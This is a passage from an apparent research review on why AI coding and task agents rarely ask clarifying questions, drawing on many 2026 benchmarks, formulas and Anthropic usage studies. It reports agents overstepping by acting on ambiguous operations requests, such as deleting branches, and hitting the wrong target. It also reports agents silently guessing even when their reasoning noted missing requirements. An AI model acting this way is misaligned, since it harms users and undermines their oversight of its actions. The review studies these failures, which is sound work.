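If this view is right, agentic training without a user should make models ask less often, even on ambiguous tasks where guessing still fails. The drop should be larger for models that asked more at the start. Adding a user afterwards should bring questions back slowly unless the developer also adds examples of asking.

The low starting rate of questions is a problem for this view. If models typically asked at most 5% of the time, as in Su and Cardie's test, later training could lower the rate by no more than five percentage points, and earlier stages would account for most of the failure to ask. Later training could lower the rate by more in settings like Vijayvargiya and colleagues' vague bug reports, where Claude Sonnet 4 asked more than half the time.

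The view also predicts more questions if a user answers them, the answers raise the success rate by enough to outweigh the penalty for asking, and ambiguous tasks are common enough or easy enough to recognize. *Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016) tested almost exactly this choice of whether to ask. Its program answered questions about films. Before each answer, a separate component decided whether to ask a simulated teacher for help. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, and each question to the teacher subtracted a fixed amount between 0 and 2.

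They compared a "good student", which had all the facts and could read every question, with a "poor student", which lacked some facts or saw misspelled questions. A "medium student" was in each position half the time. The poor student always asked when the penalty for asking was small, and asked less as the penalty grew. The good student stopped asking at a smaller penalty than the other two, and on the misspelling task it never needed to ask because it already understood every question. As the poor and medium students asked less, they became less accurate. Training on outcomes thus produced frequent questions or almost none, depending on the reward for an answer and the penalty for asking. These programs made a single explicit choice between asking and answering, so they were much less likely than a language model to stop sampling questions by accident.

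Early results from training language models with a simulated user are mixed. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model that already asked well kept asking in every GRPO run, though in one run it stopped asking second questions. In *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (2026), the model's gains in asking did not last in one run with an outcome reward, and the run later crashed.

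## The case that agents ask less because they guess intent better

Fewer questions could also be a sign of progress. A coding agent can read the repository, its tests and past changes, so it often doesn't need to ask which function a user means or what format a file should have. An agent with more background knowledge can also rule out readings of a request that no sensible user would intend. On this view, earlier agents asked because they couldn't find the answers themselves, and a good agent asks only for what it can't get without the user.

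### When a guess is good enough

As with the training reward, a question is worthwhile only if it raises the success rate enough to outweigh the burden on the user. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time after asking, and the burden of the question is as bad for the user as a 5-point drop in the success rate. Asking is then worthwhile if the agent's guesses succeed half the time, but not if they succeed 92% of the time, because asking would add only 3 points.

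In a hypothetical set of 100 underspecified tasks, the missing detail is somewhere in the files for 60, and only the user knows it for the other 40. An early agent guesses right on 50% of the first group and 10% of the second, so it should always ask. A later agent reads the files better and guesses right on 92% of the first group but still only 10% of the second, so it should ask only about the 40 tasks in the second group. The last row shows an equally capable agent that has stopped asking.

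| Agent | Questions | Successes | Successes minus cost of asking | Failures after a silent guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, always asks | 100 | 95 | 90 | 0 |
| Later, asks when it pays | 40 | 93 | 91 | 5 |
| Later, never asks | 0 | 59 | 59 | 41 |

Both later agents ask less often, but only the second does much harm. If agents ask less because they infer intent better, they should drop questions mainly where they guess correctly. If they are also getting better at recognizing what they can't infer, they should fail silently less often when they need information that only the user has.

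### Gaps that agents can fill

Some of the best evidence that agents ask less because they guess intent better comes from software repair. Pu and colleagues removed details from real bug-fixing tasks to make 100 variants. Without asking anything, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the variants in at least one of three attempts, compared with 96% of the original tasks. When given a tool for asking the user questions, it used the tool in only 11% of attempts and still solved 79%. It solved all 35 variants with benign gaps, with or without the tool.

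But the simulated user evidently had useful answers that Sonnet mostly didn't request. On the 31 variants with outcome-critical gaps, Sonnet solved 45% without the tool and 48% with it, even though it had solved 96% of the same tasks with full instructions. GPT-5.2 used the tool in 81% of attempts, and its success on those 31 rose from 0% to 71%. Some of that rise may be luck, because a score of exactly zero suggests that gaps were classed as outcome-critical partly because GPT-5.2 failed on them.

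In another test, Sonnet did adjust how often it asked questions to suit the situation. On tool-use tasks, it averaged 0.99 questions per attempt when the gap was outcome-critical and the prompt described a user waiting to help, and 0.22 when the gap was benign and the prompt described a busy executive. A considerate agent would do roughly the same, but the difference reflects a change in the prompt as well as in the gap.

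### Acting on a damaged instruction

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared how agents act when they can guess the missing part of an instruction and when they can't. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the researchers shortened "put a kettle in the shelf" to "kettle shelf". In ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, they removed information such as which of two boxes to choose for each result. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, they added a requirement that conflicted with the original one, such as a second size for the same rug.

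Five models attempted 150 episodes per environment under each of three conditions: with the full instruction, with the damaged one and permission to ask, and with the damaged one and questions blocked. Every episode was scored against the original goal. If an agent asked about a missing requirement, it received the full instruction, while questions about where things were or how to proceed got an empty reply. These are some of the results:

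| Environment | Model | Success, full instruction | Success, damaged and questions blocked | Asked when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.7% | 94.0% | 0% |
| Household | Qwen3-8B | 72.0% | 47.3% | 44.0% |
| Laboratory | GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| Laboratory | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 83.3% | 48.0% | 37.3% |
| Laboratory | Qwen3.5-Plus | 76.0% | 36.7% | 4.7% |
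| Shop | Qwen3.5-Plus | 24.0% | 8.7% | 0% |

The household results fit well with the view that agents ask less because they guess intent better. GPT-5.6 Sol never asked, and the damaged instructions barely lowered its score. The much smaller Qwen3-8B asked in 44% of episodes and lost 25 points. The stronger model had no need to ask, so its low ask rate alone is not evidence that it had lost a useful habit.

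In the laboratory, GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often, but not nearly often enough. The full instruction was worth 49 points, far more than any plausible downside of asking, yet the model asked in only about a fifth of episodes. In 62 episodes, it succeeded with the full instruction but failed with the damaged one when it could ask, and it asked nothing in 59 of them. In some, it put the object in a different box from the one it had chosen before, without asking for the missing rule.

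A few of those 62 failures were probably chance. The success rates imply that GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 14 episodes with the damaged instruction that it had failed with the full one. But chance doesn't explain the difference between episodes with and without questions. It asked in 32 episodes, and only three of those are among the 62. It didn't ask in the other 118, and half of those are. (It chose when to ask, so the two groups may also differ in difficulty.)

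In another experiment, Liu and colleagues stopped agents partway through a task, replaced the task description with "xxxx", and let them either act or ask. In household tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when its earlier steps suggested what to do next, but in only 28.9% when they left a choice open. The model may have been making a sensible inference, since an agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a safe can guess the next step. In shopping tasks, however, the model acted in 89% of responses even when a product option was still unselected.

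DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted 960 times in the shop test. In 920 of those cases, its reasoning acknowledged that the requirements were missing, and another model judged that all 920 actions depended on the missing details. In these cases, the agent did not mistakenly believe that it understood the user.

Liu and colleagues also found a way that training could make agents act without asking, even if they guess intent no better. They fine-tuned seven models on examples with complete instructions, then swapped in a different instruction that made the next recorded action wrong. In 20 of 21 combinations of model and environment, the fine-tuned model chose that action more often than the original model did. For Llama-3.1-8B in the household environment, the rate rose from 2.6% to 42.9%. The models may have learned to predict actions from the situation and rely less on the request. Most of the training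 was supervised fine-tuning, although reinforcement learning had a similar effect on one small model. The test didn't measure how often the models asked questions.

### Facts that only the user knows

Reading more files helps only if the files settle the question. In *FinInteract* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous financial questions, the relevant passages contain both the value the user wants and the value a reader would assume by default. GPT-5's accuracy rose to only 6.4% when it was given the right passages, but to 20.2% when it was allowed to ask questions.

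*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks, such as delivery routes and staff rosters, built around facts missing from the records. The agent receives a request and incomplete or outdated records, while a simulated operator knows what has changed that day. For example, a van may have to return by 10:00 although the records list 11:40. The agent can question the operator and use optimization software before submitting a plan.

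Some missing facts matter and others don't, and the benchmark measures the difference exactly. A plan's loss ℓ is 1 if nobody could carry it out, and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible plan, up to a maximum of 1. The value of learning a fact is

Δ = min over plans x of max{ℓ(x without the fact), ℓ(x with the fact)}.

Δ is the loss that even the safest plan risks if the agent doesn't know whether the fact holds. If one plan is best either way, Δ is zero and there is no reason to ask. In a task about blending candy, a new price for glucose syrup lowers the profit but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so knowing it has no value for the decision once the other facts are known. A new price for maltose changes the best recipe, so knowing it does have value. Many important facts have a "twin", a fact of the same kind about another object, that doesn't change the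 best plan.

With every fact provided, the models' plans were infeasible on 5 to 28% of tasks. With the facts hidden, their first plans were infeasible on 58 to 98%:

| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Important facts asked about | Twins asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 39% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 36% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 36% | 29% |
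| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 2% | 0% |

GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything and almost always failed, even though agents were instructed to ask before planning. GPT-6.1 Sol made the best plans and asked the most questions, so the most capable model in this test did not ask less. But it wasn't very good at choosing its questions. On the 17 tasks in the main group of larger problems, it averaged 11.2 questions and asked about 24% of the important facts and 21% of the twins.

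Tang and colleagues deliberately made the benchmark difficult to solve by guessing, checking that ignoring the hidden facts would lead to a worse plan. Asking is also difficult because the simulated operator answers only questions about specific objects. "Any other constraints?" yields no information, whereas a real dispatcher might mention the van. But the problem isn't just an artefact of the simulator. When people played the operator on 22 tasks under the same rule, DeepSeek's first plan was infeasible in 32.9% of sessions, compared with 6.3% when it had all the facts.

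### Whether stronger models gain less from asking

If models can infer what they would otherwise ask, stronger models should gain less from the answers. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found diminishing returns from interaction in coding, but on the tool-use tasks in Pu and colleagues' benchmark, access to a user raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate by 31 points and that of the smaller Gemini 3 Flash by 21. In *FinInteract*, only two of the twelve models, GPT-5 and Gemini, did better when they could ask. The others gained nothing or got worse, so a model may need to be fairly capable before it can use an answer.

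Ability makes little difference when the missing details are nearly impossible to guess. On the freelance jobs in *SWE-Clar*, Li and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5% without an interview, doing about as badly as GPT-5.6 Luna, and that interviews helped Luna more. Some of the details the agents needed were fairly arbitrary, such as how the client wanted to start the program, so even a very skilled agent could not have inferred them.

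Models that are good at following complete instructions aren't necessarily good at filling gaps. In *AM-Bench*, Huang and colleagues report that the two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates when instructions were complete, but came fourth and fifth out of five when something was unclear or missing. The order of the five models stayed the same when the researchers estimated how much answering the agents' questions would have helped.

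An agent could also ask fewer questions by learning whose vague instructions it can safely interpret. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested this with simulated partners, some of whom gave instructions that a listener could reliably complete from context. The two models rarely asked unless an instruction was underspecified, but they asked regardless of who was speaking, while human participants asked more when the partner was less reliable. The models were not using what they knew about a user to avoid unnecessary questions.

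### Silent guesses across model generations

The most direct test would give successive models the same tasks with missing information and count how often each silently guessed right. None of these benchmarks does that. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) comes closest. It gave coding agents chains of 20 requests and ran hidden tests on each piece of work they submitted as finished. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the tests on 66% of requests, Opus 5 on 81% and Opus 5.5 on 84%. Unnoticed failures therefore became rarer, as the benign view predicts. But the requests spelled out the required behavior, so these failures were coding errors rather than wrong guesses about what the user wanted.

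A guess is also less harmful if the user can see it. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 86 everyday tasks. The larger GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen and Google models more often filled gaps without saying so. If a model states that its travel plan assumes the user has a car, the user can correct that assumption before booking a hotel. Stated assumptions could replace some questions without adding silent failures, although the study didn't check whether the assumptions were right.

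Agents that weigh whether to ask should also be more careful when a mistake would do more harm. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 69 kinds of operations work, such as deleting old code branches or undoing a release. Each request had 32 versions, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. When agents acted, they hit the wrong target or did more than intended in 55.8 to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Higher stakes barely reduced their willingness to act. The agents ran in an autonomous mode with approval prompts switched off, which may have encouraged them to go ahead, but they could still have asked.

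Better inference could therefore explain a decline in questions about details that an agent can find in the code or work out from a phrase like "kettle shelf". It can't explain why agents don't ask for a sorting rule or a van's new return time, even though they usually guess these wrong and an answer would help. These failures don't show whether training removed the habit of asking such questions or never taught it.

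## The case that the ability to ask survives and needs an invitation

A model that rarely asks questions may still be able to ask good ones. On this view, a model learns to write questions in pretraining and chat tuning, and agentic training only makes it less likely to ask them unprompted. If good questions return as soon as a developer adds an instruction or an ask-user tool, the model probably had the skill already, since a sentence in a prompt can hardly teach a new one.

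Recovery, though, can mean that an agent asks more often, asks at the right time, or completes more tasks. The right time is when a task is missing something important and it is still early enough to use the answer. Asking more often is the easiest of these to produce and the least useful on its own, since an agent could do it by asking about everything.

### Coding agents that have to ask

Vijayvargiya and colleagues took the bug reports for *Ambig-SWE* from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of issues from public software projects, with tests that check each fix. They designed the vague summaries so that a coding agent would understand the general problem but couldn't solve it. One summary says only that a method fails with a certain kind of input in Python 3. When an agent asked which method, the simulated user named Header.fromstring.

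The study compared three conditions. In the first, agents received the original issue along with the developers' discussion of it. In the second, they received only the summary and had nobody to ask. In the third, they received the summary and could question a simulated user who had the full issue. The prompt in the third condition told the agent that details were missing and that it should ask for them before starting, in at most three rounds.

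All six models solved more issues when they could question the user than when they had only the summary, with a relative gain of up to 74%. They still solved fewer than when they had the original issue. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because the simulated user also knew which files needed changes, and people who report bugs often don't.

The best evidence that the ability to ask survives comes from Qwen 3 Coder. When asking was optional, it never asked a question, however strongly the prompt encouraged questions. To test how well agents use a user's help, the researchers therefore added a compulsory phase in which Qwen could write only questions and had to wait for the answers. It then asked 6.0 questions per task, more than any other model, and by one measure its questions obtained the most new information. It also solved about as many issues as Claude Sonnet 4 (the two rates were 46%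 and 41.8%).

Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe Qwen as rigidly following the usual SWE-bench format, which has no user, and suspect a limitation in its training. That would fit the view that training changed the model's default behavior, but they didn't examine the training.

The models' questions weren't equally good. Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.0 questions and got nearly as much information as Qwen, because it explored the code first and asked about what it couldn't find there. Qwen and DeepSeek-v2 asked immediately, and some of their questions were about details that were in the code. DeepSeek's questions were often too technical for the user to answer, and Claude Haiku 3.5 asked the same three types of question whatever the issue.

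The relative gains from interaction were smaller in more capable models. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think current training prepares models poorly for using answers as they work. Simple arithmetic could also be responsible. A rise from 20% to 35% of issues solved is a relative gain of 75%, while a rise from 45% to 60% adds just as many solved issues but is a relative gain of only 33%. Stronger models also need fewer answers. In one run without a user, Qwen found the right fix for a problem with two-digit years by recalling internet standards. (The issues are public, so it may also have seen the fix in pretraining.)

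### Telling vague reports from clear ones

Making an agent ask questions doesn't test whether it knows when to ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues left that decision to the agents in their experiment with vague summaries and clear original issues. Besides the neutral and strong instructions, they used a moderate one that told agents to skip questions only if they were absolutely sure that the details were complete. An agent was correct if it asked about a summary or didn't ask about an original issue, so always asking and never asking both score 50%.

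| Model | Correct, neutral | Correct, moderate | Correct, strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With the neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked questions about 19% of the vague reports and none of the clear ones. With the moderate instruction, it asked questions about 91% of the vague reports and 24% of the clear ones. The increase on vague reports fits the invitation view well. But the strong instruction didn't lead to more useful questions, since the rate on vague reports stayed at about 90% while the rate on clear ones rose to 36%.

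DeepSeek-v2 asked less often when it was encouraged to ask. It asked questions on 69% of the vague reports with the neutral instruction, 17% with the moderate one and 6% with the strong one. Vijayvargiya and colleagues call this counterintuitive and don't explain it. Llama 3.1 asked questions on almost every report with the moderate and strong instructions.

Only the two Sonnet models got above 70%, and each did best with a different instruction. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that models don't interact by default and that prompts alone can't make them reliably spot missing information. The neutral instruction already invited questions, so these numbers probably overstate how often the same agents would ask with no instruction. But an agent that ignores one instruction may respond to another. Qwen would have looked incapable of asking if the researchers had tested only the three optional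 instructions.

### Long tasks with an ask-user tool

For *LHAW*, Pu and colleagues created 285 underspecified variants of longer tasks from three benchmarks, which cover tool use, office work in a simulated software company, and software repair. They picked tasks that agents could do at least partly with full instructions, so that failures on the variants would mostly reflect the missing information. One office task originally told the agent to use an attendance file and a list of salary rates to calculate each employee's earnings. The variant still names both files and the spreadsheet to create, but doesn't say what to calculate.

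These are the average success rates across models, again allowing three attempts per task:

| Tasks | Variants | Full instructions | Details removed | Details removed, with ask-user tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 100 | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| Office work | 85 | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| Software repair | 100 | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Access to a user made up for more than half of the loss on tool-use tasks, about a third on software repair and a fifth on office work. On the 50 tool-use variants with outcome-critical gaps, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 14% without access to a user and 70% with it. Access also helped more when more details were missing, raising Opus's success on tool-use tasks by 13 points when one detail was deleted and by 42 points when two were.

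Besides giving the agents a tool, however, Pu and colleagues added a note to the prompt saying that a grader would look for exact answers, that the task might be missing critical information, and that the agent should use the tool to get it. The agents therefore didn't have to suspect on their own that something was missing, and the improvement reflects both the warning and the tool. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* used the same note in its test of spontaneous questions. Its simulated user answered questions with the deleted text, so even a poorly targeted question could get the agent everything it needed.

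Even with the warning, the same model asked at very different rates on different kinds of work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of tool-use runs and 79% of office runs, but in only 11% of software-repair runs. Gemini 3 Flash asked in 50% of tool-use runs and in no software-repair runs. Perhaps developers have put the most training into getting models to finish coding tasks without a user. But code also contains more clues about what the user wants, and the three benchmarks ran in different harnesses, so training may not explain the difference.

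Pu and colleagues also used the test that described the user as waiting or busy to measure how much the extra questions helped. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the tool-use tasks 300 times under each description and measured the gain in its average partial score, which gives credit for partly completed tasks.

| Description of the user | Questions asked | Gain in partial score (points) |
|---|---|---|
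| Supervisor, waiting in a live session | 266 | 25.6 |
| Busy with other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Busy executive, not to be disturbed | 124 | 16.7 |

With the same weights and tasks, a short note about the user more than doubled the number of questions. The extra questions had diminishing returns. Compared with the executive prompt, the prompt with no description led to 62 more questions and a 6.6-point larger gain. Describing a waiting supervisor added another 80 questions but only 2.3 more points. Sonnet evidently left out some useful questions when the prompt implied that asking would be a burden, and asked many that were less useful when the prompt implied it would not.

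### More questions without more success

Some prompts get an agent to ask more questions without helping it finish more tasks. Pu and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on the office tasks with its standard prompt and with one that made it write an explicit plan before acting. The standard agent asked about 1.3 questions per run and succeeded on 40% of the variants. The planning agent asked about 2.0 and succeeded on 37%. (Another of their counts gives the standard agent about 1.6 questions per run, which is still fewer.)

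The planning agent also asked more often when gaps were benign (88% of runs) than when they were outcome-critical (77%). The standard agent asked in 58% of benign runs and 74% of outcome-critical ones. There were only 15 benign variants, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the planning agent clearly didn't direct its extra questions to the gaps where they would have helped most.

Small gains in these tests are hard to attribute to asking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of its office runs, and its success rate rose by 6 points. But Gemini 3 Flash's partial score on software repair rose by 7 points when it had the ask-user tool, even though it asked no questions. That rise must have come from chance or from the note in the prompt. Similar effects could account for much of the improvement on office tasks, but the gains of 21 to 32 points on tool-use tasks are too large to explain this way.

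Pu and colleagues had another model look for faults in the tool-use runs that included questions. It flagged timing problems in at most 4% of any model's runs, which suggests that the agents mostly asked early enough. However, they often asked about the wrong thing. The reviewing model flagged poor targeting in about 41% of runs on average and in 58% of those that failed. It also judged that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of its runs.

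Newer models have the same difficulty. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits, some of whom leave requirements unsaid. On tasks that involve finding information, where most of these omissions occur, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked clarifying questions in more than 5% of runs (23.0% and 11.8%). Of the 609 questions asked across all models, 24% concerned something the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

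Even when agents asked about a requirement that had been omitted from the request, the question often failed to help. On information tasks, agents that asked went on to meet the requirement in only 10 of 33 cases, while agents given the original request met the same requirements 61% of the time. Such questions worked better on tasks that involved taking an action, where agents met the requirement in 14 of 20 cases. When runs of the same task were compared, four models did better in the runs where they asked a question, and five did worse.

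The user's wording had a much clearer effect on how often agents asked questions. On action tasks, agents asked in 78% of runs when the user wanted to review first and in 16% when the user told them to act. Most of the questions agents asked when the user wanted to review first were requests for confirmation, so they show that agents follow an instruction to check in but not that they notice missing information.

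### Making the decision a separate step

Agents do better when something other than the main task prompts them to look for missing information. *Ask or Assume?* compares a single agent with a pair of agents on vague versions of SWE-bench issues, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the OpenHands harness. The single agent solved 61.2% of the issues. The pair, in which one agent wrote the code and the other monitored the work for missing information, solved 69.4%. The pair asked few questions on simple issues and more on complex ones. A later version of the paper's abstract extends the finding to open-weight models.

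This is recovery in all three senses, without retraining. It suggests that Sonnet can recognize a gap when that is its only job but tends to overlook it while working on the code. But the second agent also adds computation and a fresh look at the problem, which might improve the results even without better questions. A component that keeps checking for gaps is also much more than an invitation, because it takes over part of the judgment that the single agent was supposed to exercise.

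*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* builds a similar check into the prompt of a single agent. At every step, the agent rates from 0 to 1 how uncertain the request is, and separately rates its confidence in the next action. An agent returning one of two shirts could be certain how to submit the return but not know which shirt the user meant, and a single score would hide that difference. The prompt also tells the agent to consider whether a real user would accept any valid option or probably has a particular one in mind. According to the paper, this method led to better clarification than existing approaches on several benchmarks and with several models.

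### Why recovery doesn't settle the cause

These results are strong evidence that training did not erase the ability to ask. Qwen 3 Coder went from asking no questions to asking six per task without any change to its weights, and the answers helped it solve more issues. But it may still have learned during training not to use that ability.

The earlier formula for the probability of asking makes this clearer. Let z be the model's own tendency to ask and b the push from an invitation, so that the probability of asking is

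p = 1/(1 + e^(−(z + b))).

Suppose agentic training lowers z from −1 to −4. With no invitation (b = 0), the ask rate falls from 27% to 2%, so the model loses more than nine in ten of the questions it used to ask. With an invitation (b = 8), the ask rate falls only from 99.9% to 98%. Someone who tested only the trained model would see the invitation raise its ask rate from 2% to 98% and might wrongly conclude that training had done no harm.

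The same jump could occur even if training never changed z. A harness with instructions to finish without stopping, or with no way for the agent to reach the user, acts like a negative b. Removing that obstacle would restore the questions just as quickly. This is realistic because DeepSeek V4 Pro's ask rate in *AM-Bench* ranged from 3% to 47% depending on the harness. Or z may have been low before agentic training, as the low ask rates of chat models suggest.

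Comparing checkpoints from before and after agentic training, using prompts that don't invite questions, could separate these explanations. If training produced the default, the model should ask fewer questions at the later checkpoint, but if the default comes from the harness, the rate should stay the same until the harness changes. The experiments with invitations all used finished models, so their results don't allow this comparison.

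These results narrow down what training might have damaged. Most models can write a useful question when they have to, but few can reliably tell when one is needed. Even that weakness may not come from agentic training. Llama 3.1, released in 2024, before most agentic training, did no better than chance at telling vague reports from clear ones.

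## The case that users and raters prefer agents that do not ask

Agents may also rarely ask questions because people don't want them to. Users can show this preference by telling an agent to get on with the work or by switching off its approval prompts. Raters whose judgments are used in training can show it by scoring a direct answer above a question. If so, developers would end up with agents that seldom ask even without outcome rewards.

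### How people supervise a coding agent

Much of the data on users comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. By default, Claude Code needs the user's approval before it edits a file or runs a command. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong.

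Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts and that many stop paying close attention to what they approve. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that users tire of these prompts and that constantly asking them to click "OK" won't make agents safe. In auto mode, a second model judges the riskier actions in the user's place. If the model blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach, and it asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

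These are clear signs of impatience with permission requests, which are different from clarifying questions. The harness produces a permission prompt whenever its rules call for one, while the model decides whether to ask a clarifying question. A user who turns on automatic approval can still get a question about which branches to delete. It is also easy to approve an action without reading the prompt, but much harder to answer "the blue shirt or the white one?" without reading it.

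People hand over many decisions to coding agents. In an analysis of 500,000 coding-related interactions, Anthropic classified 79% of Claude Code conversations as automation, where the AI performs the task directly, compared with 49% on its chat product. Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. They might well resent being asked which files to change, but a question about what counts as done concerns a decision they usually make themselves.

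The same study found that each message from an expert led to about 12 agent actions, compared with five for a novice. Experts may be more willing to let the agent work alone, but their instructions may also give it less to ask about. The classifier rated expertise partly by how precisely people framed their instructions.

### How often Claude Code asks

Despite all this delegation, Anthropic's February study found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic also says that it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. These findings complicate the premise that agents rarely ask, though they come from the company that sells the agent. The study also lists the most common reasons for each kind of stop:

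| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or supply technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was stuck, too slow or doing too much | 17% |
| To ask about a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They could carry on without more help | 7% |
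| To ask for logins or access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step, such as testing, themselves | 7% |
| To have an action approved | 11% | Their requirements had changed | 5% |

Only 13% of Claude's stops were explicitly about vague requests, although some of its stops to offer a choice between approaches were probably clarifying questions too. Claude sorted the stops into these groups. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that how often it stops may be affected by product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan for approval before making changes.

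Independent data gives a less favorable picture. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. The researchers conclude that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

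Both accounts could be right. Because interruptions are rare, an agent can ask more often than people interrupt it and still ask in only a small minority of turns. Interruptions are also a poor measure of how often users have to correct an agent, since these developers were ten times as likely to object after the agent had stopped as to interrupt it. Questions wouldn't have prevented all of those objections, because some were about ordinary bugs. But these users did care about the details, and the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who had a stable goal and meticulously corrected the agent's output.

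### Whether people dislike the questions

When people actually answer clarifying questions, they seem to like the result. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. The assistant asked half of them two questions before making its recommendation. Those participants were more satisfied (5.3 versus 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and felt better understood. Only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort.

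The questions in this experiment were unusually easy to like, because the researchers had picked the best of three candidates for each one, every question offered two options, and the participants were already waiting at the screen. Users of agents may be away when a question comes. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks in the background, with users returning only every few hours. A question two minutes into such a task could hold it up for hours.

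Satisfaction also didn't mean people made better decisions. Zheng and colleagues made two of each participant's three recommendations break a stated requirement, for example by suggesting a lock that would arrive after the deadline. Participants who had answered questions accepted 52% of these flawed recommendations unchanged, while the others accepted 39%. They also spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the recommendations, compared with 81 seconds for the others. A developer who rewarded satisfaction alone could therefore encourage questions that make users less careful.

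Some researchers build the user's burden into their scores instead of asking users about it. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, replay recorded coding sessions with new agents and a simulated user. If an agent meets a share s of the user's goals, its score is

s × (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1),

where n_real is the number of messages the real user sent after the opening request, and n_sim is the number the simulated user sends in the replay. Suppose the real user sent four. A new agent that also needs four keeps its full score, but if it asks a question that requires one more message, its score falls by a sixth. The answer would have to raise success from, say, 70% to 84% just to make up for this. If the question prevents a later correction, though, the number of messages stays the same and there is no penalty. The formula treats every message alike, so answering "the blue one" is as much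 of a burden as explaining at length why the work is wrong.

### Rating one reply at a time

Preference training can discourage questions even if users would welcome them. A rater usually compares possible next replies to a conversation. A direct answer looks complete, while a question makes the user do something and hasn't yet produced any benefit. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, express the problem formally. Standard preference training looks for the model behavior with the highest expected value of

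U(θ, q, a),

where θ is what the user wants, q is the request and a is a single reply. A user cares about the value of the whole exchange,

U(θ, q, a₁, o₁, a₂, …),

where o₁ is the user's response to the first reply. A question may have low value as a₁ but make a₂ much better, and the first formula leaves out that improvement. Raters may also misjudge θ, because they are guessing what somebody else wanted.

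Herlihy and colleagues found that GPT-4 mostly answered vague requests directly or hedged with a long reply that covered many possibilities. This fits their explanation, which they offer as a conjecture. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, also only speculate that chat models presume one interpretation because of the practice of rating single replies.

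They did, however, test a remedy, which is to rate a question only after someone has answered it. For each factual question, they simulated k users who expected different answers. Each user replied to the model's clarifying question, and the model then gave that user a final answer. The score for the clarifying question was

(1/k) × Σ EM(ŷᵢ, yᵢ),

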